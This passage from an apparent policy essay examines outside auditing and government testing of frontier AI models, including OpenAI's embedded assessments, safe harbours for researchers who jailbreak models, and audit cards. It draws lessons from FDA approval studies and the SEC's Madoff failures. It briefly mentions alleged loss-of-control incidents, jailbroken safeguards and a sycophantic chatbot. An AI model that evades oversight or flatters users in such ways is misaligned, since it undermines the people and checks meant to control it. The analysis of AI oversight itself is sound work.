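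Press accounts of the agreements don't mention who can end one early. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution, and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can still decline to renew an expired engagement, since no law requires it to host evaluators. METR's second assessment and Transluce's return in 2027 therefore depend on OpenAI still wanting them after it has seen their first findings.

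Critics mostly object that this is not what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. According to thezvi, none of the assessments covers an embedded evaluator's most important job, checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

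OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He now accuses the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may be more careful about what they tell assessors. OpenAI told NPR in response that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

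The critics are right about the promise, but it is a poor baseline for judging whether outsiders have lost access. The agreements give evaluators much more access than they had before. Three people spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, a total of 18 working days on site. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days.

OpenAI cited confidentiality, security and the lack of standards as reasons for the limits, and does not seem to have used government testing as an excuse. Government pressure may have helped the evaluators. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. But OpenAI had other reasons to want credible outside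 evaluators. Altman had made his promise before the accord, and California sued the company the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The accord could still lead private auditing to displace government testing. A government that has asked companies to find their own auditors may see less need to pay for a public testing centre, and CAISI had been losing capacity for months. Private assessors who depend on OpenAI's invitation would then replace officials who answered to someone other than OpenAI.

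### Researchers without an invitation

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI use public information and products that anyone can access. The researchers who do this work don't need a developer's invitation, and they have no early access to lose. But a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue, because testing whether a model will help with an attack usually means asking it to, which its terms of use forbid.

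Chatbot providers suspended some of the GAO investigators' accounts during their work. The investigators had the backing of a congressional auditor and could continue with other accounts. A doctoral student whose research depends on one account has more to lose, and might choose a subject less likely to get it suspended.

Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2024 that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. In 2025 they proposed how outsiders should report flaws and how developers should receive the reports. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but only for researchers who follow established best practices, and without creating a gap in liability. The condition addresses the objection that any criminal whom a developer caught asking about explosives could claim to be doing research. However, if only accredited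 auditors can meet it, it will exclude the uninvited hackers and students who need protection most.

Developers have moved some way towards promising not to punish good-faith research on any of their models. Anthropic's HackerOne programme, which opened after Fable 5 returned, gives outsiders an approved way to submit jailbreaks. But this is a narrower commitment, because it covers only one model and the kind of flaw that Anthropic most wants to hear about. It may not help a researcher studying whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Brundage and colleagues were still asking for safe harbours in January 2026, which suggests that earlier proposals had not produced general protection.

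Government testing seems to have had little direct effect on these researchers, but government control over releases has at times prevented their work. While officials restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners and Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, nobody else could test either model, so even a strong safe harbour would not have helped uninvited researchers.

### Assurance levels and audit cards

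When a government, a security firm and a non-profit have all tested a model, readers can't give each test equal weight, because one evaluator may have had three days with a near-final version and another four months inside the company. Two proposals would require evaluators to state how much confidence their work deserves.

Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses internally. At the top level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading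 developers, and Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Audit conclusions would also carry conditions and expire when these no longer held, for instance after the developer changed the model.

Apollo's pilot would fit somewhere between the first two levels. Its access to unreleased models and training records goes well beyond that of ordinary pre-release testing. But Apollo still relies on OpenAI to select the staff and confirm what they say, and it is examining one kind of danger rather than the whole company.

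A single number is easy to remember, which helps a public that won't read a system card, but it is also easy to misread. The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an audit could establish at Level 2 that a model is dangerous. A developer that advertised "Level 2 assurance" without stating the audit's conclusion would gain much the same unearned reputation as one that advertised a government test. The proposal's listed authors also include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, which would all gain work from it, although listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

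Staufer and colleagues prefer a form with several fields, which they call an audit card. It has six:

- who the auditors are and what they know
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Auditors must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports on these nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did worst on how auditors were chosen and paid (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35), which a reader most needs to estimate how many flaws a test would have caught.

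The joint British and American report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the best scores, averaging about 1.2. It got full marks for its justifications, its discussion of limitations and its account of what the institutes tested, but 1 for access and 0 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Readers can easily find out that taxpayers fund AISI, but not what Anthropic and the institutes agreed about access or publication.

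Anthropic's one-sentence description of CAISI's tests of Fable 5 omits most of the information that the same form scores. It names the testers and mentions that they examined both the old and new safeguards, which might earn 1 point for each of those two items, but it earns nothing for the other seven. The resulting average of 0.22 equals the lowest scores in the survey, which went to reports on models from Mistral and DeepSeek. The comparison is harsh because a sentence in a company's announcement isn't meant to be an evaluation report, but AISI's few paragraphs on the same model would score much better.

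The scores measure how thoroughly a report describes a test, so a poor test with a complete card would still score well, though the card would help an expert recognise the test as poor. Developers may not object much to filling one in. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI wants testers to state which safeguards they faced, how they attacked them and how much effort they were allowed. Apollo's two reports will be a good chance to see whether OpenAI accepts that much disclosure about its own models, since Apollo has an explicit right to describe the conditions it worked under.

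## What people infer from official approval: experiments on drugs and AI labels

Most people will never read an audit card. They will hear that an official body examined a model and guess what that means. Researchers have spent years measuring similar guesses about medicines, which in the United States need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The experiments on AI are newer, and their results conflict on whether an official-looking label changes people's minds.

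### What Americans think drug approval means

FDA approval means the agency thinks a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. An approved drug can still work only slightly or have serious side effects. The evidence can also be limited. According to Schwartz and Woloshin's slides, *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, the studies behind a typical new drug last about 14 weeks and involve about 450 patients, and unforeseen harms often emerge only after many more people have taken it.

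In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin, physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, published a national randomised trial of how well the public understands what FDA approval means. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports a sample of 2,944 adults from a research panel of about 30,000 households. Of these, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The People's Pharmacy, which quotes some of the questionnaire, also gives the 39% figure, but says the 25% believed that only extremely effective drugs can be advertised to consumers.

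The trial also tested whether an explanation would help. Participants imagined that they had vascular disease and chose between two free drugs with the same side effects. One lowered cholesterol and reduced heart attacks. The other had only been shown to lower cholesterol, a surrogate outcome, meaning a laboratory measure that doctors hope will translate into better health. In the control group, which got no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. The share was 71% in a second group, which read that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into benefits for patients. It was also 71% in a third group, which got the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

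The researchers then randomly reassigned everyone and offered them two heartburn drugs that differed only in age. Explaining that rare but serious side effects may emerge after a new drug goes on sale raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%. Extra advice again made no difference.

In both comparisons, the explanation dissuaded about three in ten of the people who would otherwise have chosen the less proven drug (12 of 41, and 19 of 66). That is a large effect for a sentence or two. But 29% still chose a cholesterol drug with no proven effect on heart attacks over one that prevented them, even though both were free. Some of them probably didn't read carefully, as some real patients don't.

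Doctors make similar mistakes. Deak (2016), in *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards*, describes a survey by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues in which 692 of 1,148 internists and specialists responded. Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers* reports that 73% of the doctors thought approval meant a drug was as effective as those already approved, which the FDA does not require. Pharmacists did better in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, where 58% knew that approval does not mean this. However, fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists contacted replied, and those who did were probably the most interested. Of those who replied, 91% knew that approval means benefits outweigh harms, but 83% were wrong about the statistical and clinical results it requires. So people can know what approval means in general and still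 overestimate the evidence behind it.

Cancer patients vary even more in what they think approval means. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* reports interviews in which many took it to mean that a drug was "safe and effective" or that its benefits outweighed its risks. Others assumed that the drug helped most people or worked better than the standard treatment, and some doubted that it would help them much. Almost all knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several approval pathways. News of AI testing could cause the same confusion, because "government test" can mean a few hours of attacks on a filter or several weeks of laboratory trials.

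### How much one word adds

Surveys like these cannot show how much of people's optimism comes from official approval and how much from a general faith in medicine. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (Krishnamurti et al., 2015) came closer to separating the two because it kept the facts constant and changed only the wording.

The FDA designates some drugs for serious diseases as "breakthrough" therapies based on promising early evidence, and then speeds up their development. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) describes an experiment in which 597 people online each read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug, based on an FDA press release. The drug had shrunk tumours, and its approval was conditional. One description said the drug met the breakthrough criteria but did not use the word.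 Two others added either "promising" or "breakthrough".

| Description | Rated the drug very or completely effective | Rated the evidence strong or extremely strong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| With "promising" | 23% | 59% |
| With "breakthrough" | 25% | 63% |

The evidence for the drug was identical in all three rows, so the word "breakthrough" added the extra 14 percentage points in the first column without any extra evidence. The remaining two descriptions added an explanation that approval might be, or was, contingent on further evidence, which reduced the share of participants who wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. Participants were 36 on average, much younger than most lung cancer patients, and people who have the disease might read more carefully or be more hopeful.

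According to AJMC, every FDA announcement of an approved breakthrough drug contained "breakthrough", and nearly half contained "promising". Woloshin told The Medicine Maker's *Breaking Bad Language* that neutral terms and actual numbers would help people judge new drugs more accurately. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but gave no numbers from CAISI. If readers respond to that phrase as people did to "breakthrough", it alone would add to whatever trust they already placed in an official test.

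### Why explanations helped and disclaimers did not

American dietary supplements carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the manufacturer's claims. Kesselheim and co-authors reviewed 11 studies of this disclaimer in 2015. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* reports that consumers either failed to notice it or said it did not change their view. When researchers randomly assigned people to see products with or without the disclaimer, the two groups' opinions hardly differed. Many people still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product just after reading the disclaimer.

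The trade publication MM+M adds that FDA approval made consumers think a product safer, but many dismissed the notice as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", so a statement that there had been no approval did not lower their trust. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from disclaimers the government requires in advertising, and argued that telling people to avoid something often has the opposite effect.

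This seems to conflict with Schwartz and Woloshin's result, where a sentence or two changed many people's choices. The supplement disclaimer did little even when experimenters put it in front of people, so small print can't fully explain the difference. The drug explanations gave people a reason to choose one product over another, which the disclaimer can't do because most supplements carry the same one. People also learned from the drug explanations what was unknown and why it mattered to them, for instance that nobody knew whether a drug would help patients live longer. The disclaimer states only that an agency has not evaluated a statement. These studies don't show which difference matters more.

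AISI's general warnings that its tests don't certify a model are like the supplement disclaimer, since they would be equally true of every model. A caveat about the specific test would be more useful, such as AISI's account, in the system card, of its partial jailbreak of Fable 5. The drug trial suggests that adding a sentence of that kind to Anthropic's later statement could have changed some readers' minds.

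The supplement studies also show that people assume products have passed official checks that never took place. In the largest survey in the review, with 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that a government agency must approve weight-loss products and similar supplements as effective before they go on sale. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports a lower figure from the FDA's own survey of 1,744 adults, in which about 25% wrongly believed that the agency approves dietary supplements and another 25% didn't know. If people reason similarly about AI, news that governments test frontier models could improve the reputation of models that no government has tested.

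The FDA may soon require the disclaimer less often. Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules* reports that critics worry this would weaken consumers' understanding, but the evidence in the review suggests that their understanding is already weak.

### The audit expectation gap

Accountants have argued about a similar problem for half a century. A company's auditor checks samples of its records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated. Many investors believe the auditor has searched thoroughly for fraud or vouched for the company's financial health. In 1974 Carl Liggio, a lawyer who worked for an accounting firm, used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between the performance auditors expect of themselves and what the public expects of them.

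In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter identified three causes of the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. The public may expect something no auditor could reasonably deliver, it may expect something feasible that the profession's standards don't require, or an auditor may fail to meet the standards. Explaining audits better is a good remedy only for the first cause. For the other two, the profession should change its standards or its conduct.

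All three occur in AI testing. Someone who expects AISI to guarantee that a model is safe expects more than the science allows. Someone who expects a government test to check whether a model helps with conventional bombs expects something feasible, as GAO's tests showed, but outside CAISI's usual subjects. AISI's failure to watch its cyber runs live in July was a plain mistake in how it ran the tests. A disclaimer about the limits of testing would lower expectations in all three cases, even where the better response is to test more or test properly.

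Michael Power, a British accounting professor, went further in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that audits can produce comfort more or less independently of what they find. Auditors can't check everything a large organisation does, so they check its own systems of control. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit. A clean report shows that the paperwork is in order, but outsiders also feel reassured about the activity behind it, which the auditors may have barely examined. When a scandal follows, people blame the particular auditor and demand more audits, so the failure does little damage to the general belief in auditing.

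Power's description does not fit AISI very well. AISI's testers attack the model itself and report how often they succeed, which is much closer to crash-testing a car than to reading the manufacturer's quality manual. The description fits the White House Accord better, because there the companies agreed to outside assessments of their internal safety controls. Such an assessment could find that OpenAI follows all its procedures without showing that those procedures would stop a dangerous agent.

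A serious objection to Power is that he mostly showed how audits could comfort people without informing them, and did not measure how often this happens. Comfort may also be justified when an audit finds nothing, because the prospect of being caught can keep a company honest. Companies plainly fear an auditor's criticism, since a bad opinion can frighten lenders and investors, and they would have no reason to if the ritual were enough. The recall of Fable 5, despite all its testing, also fits poorly with a strong version of the theory. The breakthrough experiment supports a weaker version, in which official language adds some confidence beyond what the evidence justifies, but people still pay attention to the evidence.

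### Experiments with labels on AI systems

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on whether people trust an AI system more when it carries a certificate. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, in a sample that matched the census. Participants considered six uses of AI, three with low stakes, such as recommending music, and three with high stakes, such as medical diagnosis. The certificate was the Digital Trust Label of a Swiss foundation, whose auditors check a service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

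The label significantly increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, and more so when the stakes were high. This would be worrying if it carried over to government tests, because people would rely on a label most where mistakes do the most harm. But in the interviews, the label eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI worked, which is sensible for a label that deals largely with data and security.

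In the survey, the same people gave ratings with and without the label (a within-subjects design). This makes small effects easier to detect, but it also draws attention to the label and lets participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Krishnamurti's trial shows how much a direct comparison can matter. When separate groups rated the cancer drug, the word "breakthrough" changed the top effectiveness ratings by 14 percentage points. When people had to choose between a "breakthrough" drug and one described as meeting the breakthrough criteria, 92% chose the first, though the two descriptions meant the same thing.

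In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people, split into separate groups, to imagine investing inherited money through a financial adviser. Some had an automated adviser and learned nothing about its quality. Others read that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser as unbiased, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their investment preferences into account. A further group had a certified human adviser. The type of assurance made almost no difference to trust, although it did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser.

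With about 130 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. By a standard calculation, groups that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Participants also tended to invest more with the mathematically verified adviser. According to the abstract, the medians were €65,000 and €50,000, but participants had only €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these three figures must be wrong.

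Participants' trust changed substantially when Tausch and colleagues told them whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and the label had a much smaller effect. An AI company might therefore gain little trust from a government test and lose a lot from a visible accident, whatever the test found.

The earlier work that Tausch and colleagues review is just as mixed. One study of online shops found that seals increased trust, while an earlier study of labels and a 2024 experiment on AI certification found no effect. One possible explanation is that labels help only products that people distrust to begin with. If so, an unknown developer would gain more from a government test than a famous developer would. People may also overstate how much they care about certification. In one survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations or certificates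 were very important in choosing a financial adviser.

The newest experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), again favour labels. Simple certification labels raised trust and intended use in three studies, and labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI raised them further. People who had seen labelled systems also trusted unlabelled ones less. The supplement surveys suggest the opposite, since people in them assumed that the government had checked everything. The results may differ because people who have seen a label notice when it is missing. Chatbots do not carry a government seal, so users can't easily tell which models a government has tested.

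Warnings seem to work less well than certificates. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a label warning of this tendency or its impact. The warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. If trust is normally distributed, the largest of these effects means that a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings had even less effect on whether people were swayed by the chatbot's advice, and none on how understood they felt. The pleasant experience of using a model could similarly weaken the effect of a caveat about its test.

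None of these experiments told participants that a government institute had examined a model. The Swiss label comes from a foundation, and the robo-advisor's certificate came from an unnamed agency. It is also not obvious that people would prefer a government certifier. Scharowski's interviewees strongly preferred independent audits, but Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found mixed preferences between third-party certificates and ones developers issue themselves.

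### How far the drug results apply to AI

Before a drug can be approved, its manufacturer has to submit evidence to the FDA, which can legally keep the drug off the market if the evidence is too weak. People can therefore infer from approval alone that the FDA found the evidence strong enough, but they can't infer anything comparable from the fact that AISI tested a model. If people trusted both announcements equally, they would be much more mistaken about the AI model.

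People may not trust AI tests as much as they trust drug approvals. "Tested" is a weaker claim than "approved", and far fewer people have heard of AISI or CAISI than of the FDA. Users also catch chatbots making mistakes every day, whereas a patient can rarely tell whether a cholesterol pill is working. On the other hand, people's belief in official checks on supplements shows that they can credit the government with a verdict it never gave, and the US commerce secretary did say that his office had approved Fable 5. We can't assume that 39% of the public misreads an AI test because 39% misreads drug approval. But people probably also read too much into official language about AI, and general disclaimers probably do little to correct them.

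A patient who overrates a drug risks his own health, but the dangers that AISI and CAISI test for, such as help with a biological weapon, mostly fall on people other than the user. Someone could think a model very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist and still use it for homework. Willingness to use an AI system, which several of the label experiments measured, is therefore weak evidence of whether official testing makes the public less watchful. It would be more useful to measure whether people want a model investigated further, or how seriously they take a later report that it is dangerous.

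A good experiment would describe the same model to five groups. One group would hear nothing about testing, and another would hear only that a government institute had tested the model. The other three would also hear that it had been tested, along with a clean result, a bad result or a general disclaimer. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. If Power is right in the strong sense, the bad result would make little difference to these estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.11 standard deviations between two groups, the experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group. That is 6,500 in all, a little over twice as many as Schwartz and Woloshin had.

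## The US securities regulator and Bernard Madoff: examinations that reassured investors

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known Wall Street trading firm and an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme. He invented the trades on his clients' statements and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. He confessed in December 2008 and later received a 150-year prison sentence. Prosecutors estimated that he cost investors at least $13 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*.

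By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American securities markets, had conducted five inquiries related to Madoff's investment business. In *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), the agency's inspector general, David Kotz, explained how it had missed the fraud. He found that the SEC's examinations had encouraged some of Madoff's clients to invest. These clients had real savings at stake, whereas the experiments on drug and AI labels mostly asked people to imagine a choice.

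### Six complaints and five inquiries

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) lists six substantive complaints that should have made the SEC ask whether Madoff was trading at all.

| Received | From | Main warning | What the SEC opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Not given | An unregistered firm was offering "100%" safe investments with very steady returns | An examination and an investigation, 1992 |
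| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst and fraud examiner | Madoff's returns were impossible; the 2005 version gave about 30 red flags | An investigation in 2006, after the third version |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns, and his options trading looked doubtful | An examination, mainly in 2004 |
| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC staff found while examining another investment firm | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading | An examination, mainly in 2005 |
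| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Madoff might be running a huge and sophisticated scheme | Nothing separate |
| December 2006, again in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's assets with his firm's, and kept two sets of records | Nothing separate |

The SEC also knew of two magazine articles from 2001 that questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady. That year its New York office turned down Markopolos's submission one day after receiving it.

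In 1992 the SEC suspected that the firm in the first complaint was itself a Ponzi scheme, and learned that all its investments went through Madoff. A court transcript from the Department of Justice names the men the SEC took to court as Avellino and Bienes. The SEC made sure their customers got their money back, but seems not to have considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients, which is how a Ponzi scheme pays people. The examiners checked Depository Trust Company (DTC) records, which show how many shares each broker holds, but they got them from Madoff instead of the DTC.

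The examinations of 2004 and 2005 both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. They tested the suspicion that Madoff used what he knew about orders at his trading firm to produce steady returns for his investment clients. That theory depended on the clients' trades being real. Madoff never made those trades, so he couldn't have used them for front-running, and examinations focused on it were bound to turn out well for him.

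The Washington team chose to focus on front-running because it was the group's speciality, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a follow-up study by outside experts. The team drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for independent data on Madoff's trades, but never sent it. Staff later claimed that the data would have taken too long to review. In January 2004 an SEC manager and the hedge fund manager discussed whether Madoff carried out his strategy at all, but nobody changed the plan.

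The New York examiners put most of their questions to Madoff himself. He told them he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options. That contradicted the emails that had prompted the examination, but the examiners dropped the subject. Their office also wrote to Barclays, the bank that Madoff said cleared trades for his London brokers. Barclays replied that he had recently opened an account, which showed no recent transactions, and that a British affiliate also dealt with him. The official who got the reply did not follow it up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it. They learned of the Washington examination only when Madoff told them.

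The 2006 investigation began with Markopolos's allegation of a Ponzi scheme, but its staff spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the hedge funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own clients. They asked the NASD whether he held any options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and did not follow up. They drafted a letter to his supposed European trading partners but decided not to send it.

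In May 2006 Madoff told the investigators that his returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for the market, and he gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* reports that he expected them to call the DTC on Monday morning and expose him, but nobody called. Madoff had to register as an adviser that year, but the SEC unit that examines advisers never examined him afterwards.

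### The check that nobody made

Madoff's firm held its clients' shares itself, so any shares he had bought for them in American markets would have appeared in the firm's account at the Depository Trust Company (DTC). To check, an examiner needed only to compare a client's paperwork with the DTC's figure for the same day.

The inspector general's experts made this comparison in 2009, using papers that the New York examiners had collected from Madoff four years earlier. On 26 January 2005 one client, the Fairfield Sentry fund, supposedly held 35,682,300 shares in a sample of 14 large companies. The DTC's records showed that Madoff's entire firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one four-hundredth as many.

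The experts then checked trading volumes for another client, Kingate, over four days in March 2005. For every stock and every day they checked, Kingate's statements showed 2 to 12 times as much trading as Madoff's whole firm had reported to the NASD. The firm's total should have been larger, since it included trades for everyone else.

American records leave out trades made in Europe, where Madoff claimed to do some of his trading, so the mismatch alone would not have proved fraud. But the European market for American shares was small, so examiners with these figures would have had a strong reason to ask regulators there about his trades. Although the experts already knew about the fraud, they did not need hindsight to choose this test, because people had been asking the SEC for years whether the trades existed.

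In prison, Madoff himself told Kotz that the scheme would have been easy to see in the DTC's records, according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot*. He isn't a reliable witness, but the experts' figures support him on this point.

Several things kept the examiners from checking. Both examination teams were fairly inexperienced and lacked people who knew how to verify investment returns. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes a finding that some of the SEC staff involved had mostly done general litigation and had little experience with share and options trading. The New York examiners thought they might be legally liable if they contacted the feeder funds, which collected money from investors and placed it with Madoff. The Washington Times (2009) reports that Kotz told senators junior staff were "too trusting" and got too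 little support when they had doubts. He thought many of them didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme.

The head of the examinations office pointed out that she had few examiners for many firms. A staff shortage may explain why the 2004 examination began more than six months after the complaint, but it hardly explains why the office didn't send a letter that someone had already written. Kotz found no evidence of corruption, though an SEC official had a romance with Madoff's niece and later married her.

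### What Madoff told hesitant investors

The SEC examined Madoff's business several times without finding fraud. He volunteered this to potential investors, and when they hesitated, he cited the examinations to calm their doubts.

Kotz found that the SEC's work had reassured people who were unsure about Madoff and had the effect of "encouraging additional individuals and entities to invest with him". He said they also took comfort from SEC inquiries into firms that did business with Madoff. In his testimony, he did not name any of these investors or estimate how many there were or how much they had invested. The follow-up study repeats that investors "relied on SEC examinations", but it cites Kotz's first report for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

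Kotz was also investigating the SEC rather than investors. His team interviewed or took testimony from 122 people who knew about the SEC's inquiries. These interviews help explain why examiners didn't send a letter, but they don't give a representative picture of Madoff's clients. His finding is credible evidence that the examinations reassured some investors, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the money came in because of them.

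Investors who did rely on the examinations inferred that Madoff's business was safe because the government had examined it, much as a reader might about a model after hearing that AISI had tested it. The formula for a clean result implies that an examination with almost no chance of catching a Ponzi scheme should leave an investor's suspicion almost unchanged. To apply the formula, the investor would have had to know that the examiners had looked for front-running and never confirmed that a trade had taken place.

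It was reasonable to assume that the SEC's examiners had confirmed some of Madoff's trades. The experts' report notes that the feeder funds, their advisers and their auditors could not get the data on those trades without special legal authority. The SEC could. When only the regulator can make the decisive check, others sensibly leave it to the regulator, and they cannot tell if it hasn't been made.

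### The people who were not reassured

Markopolos sent the SEC three versions of his complaint over more than five years. In the last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he argued that Madoff's returns were too consistent and that Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed. Time reports that an SEC branch chief, who had taken an "instant dislike" to Markopolos, would not pick up the thick file on Madoff that he offered.

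Kotz also found that many private firms had looked into Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise. They had no power to demand documents and worked from the same warning signs that the SEC had dismissed. Unlike the SEC, they asked whether his strategy could produce his results. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and use options to limit gains and losses, an approach that some in the industry considered common and unsophisticated. Yet for more than ten years, his returns were unrelated to the rises and falls of the stock market.

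The options were the easiest part to check from outside, because anyone who buys an option needs somebody to sell it. The hedge fund manager who complained in 2003 found that volume on the Chicago exchange was too low for the trading Madoff supposedly did there. An employee at the firm whose emails the SEC found in 2004 reasoned that Madoff could not be trading on an exchange, because the volume was too low, or privately, because nobody could plausibly be taking the other side of so many deals. Both critics understood options, which most of Madoff's clients presumably did not, and they tested his explanation.

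This is good evidence that official examinations did not stop all private scrutiny, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on the people doing it. The hedge fund manager did his research in 1998 and 2003, before either of the later examinations, so he could not have known then that Madoff would pass them. We would need evidence from professionals who heard about a clean examination while they were still deciding to know whether it would have made them less careful.

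Private suspicion also did little to protect other investors. A fund that distrusted Madoff could keep its money out and had no duty to tell outsiders why. The firm with the emails had money with Madoff when its staff worked out that he must be misrepresenting his trades, and the SEC learned of their analysis only because it came across the emails in a routine examination. The anonymous investor who complained in 2005 had already withdrawn more than $5 million. Those who did speak up mostly went to the SEC, so a bad examination could waste their work as well as the SEC's.

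### What investors might have done anyway

Investors had other reasons to trust Madoff. His trading firm was well known, he sat on SEC advisory committees and industry boards, and his clients' statements showed steady profits year after year. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, a defence of one of the SEC's enforcement lawyers, points out that Madoff had deceived experienced professionals and investors for many years. The law firm was defending its client, but the point is fair, because the fraud was already large and years old when the examinations of 2004 and 2005 began.

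Nobody can observe what the same investors would have done if the SEC had never examined Madoff. Comparing clients who heard about the examinations with clients who didn't would not reliably show the effect either, because Madoff mentioned the examinations to people who were hesitating. The clients who heard about them were probably already more doubtful, so they might have invested less often than the rest even if the examinations persuaded many of them.

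Losses that came from the SEC's failure to catch Madoff are also easy to misattribute to the reassurance its examinations gave investors. A competent examination in 1992 would probably have ended the scheme 16 years earlier and spared nearly everyone who invested later, whether or not they had heard of the SEC's work. Reassurance caused only the losses of people who would otherwise have stayed away or withdrawn their money sooner. Kotz's findings establish the failure to catch Madoff in great detail, but the effect of reassurance only in outline.

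Madoff was also a criminal who deceived his examiners and then used the failed examinations to recruit victims. An AI developer that overstates what a government test found may believe that its model is safe, and may have disclosed the tester's doubts elsewhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The SEC could also demand records from the firms it regulated and take offenders to court, which AISI and CAISI cannot do, so investors had some reason to think that it would have acted if anything was badly wrong. An AI company's customers have less reason to draw that conclusion from a voluntary test, though they may not know that the test was voluntary.

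The SEC's examinations office accepted all 37 of the experts' recommendations, which included confirming a sample of trades with an outside party and no longer relying on a firm's own word about whether trades took place. The recommendations covered how to conduct an examination but did not address what a firm may tell investors about having been examined.

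## European bank stress tests of 2010 and 2011: passed banks that failed

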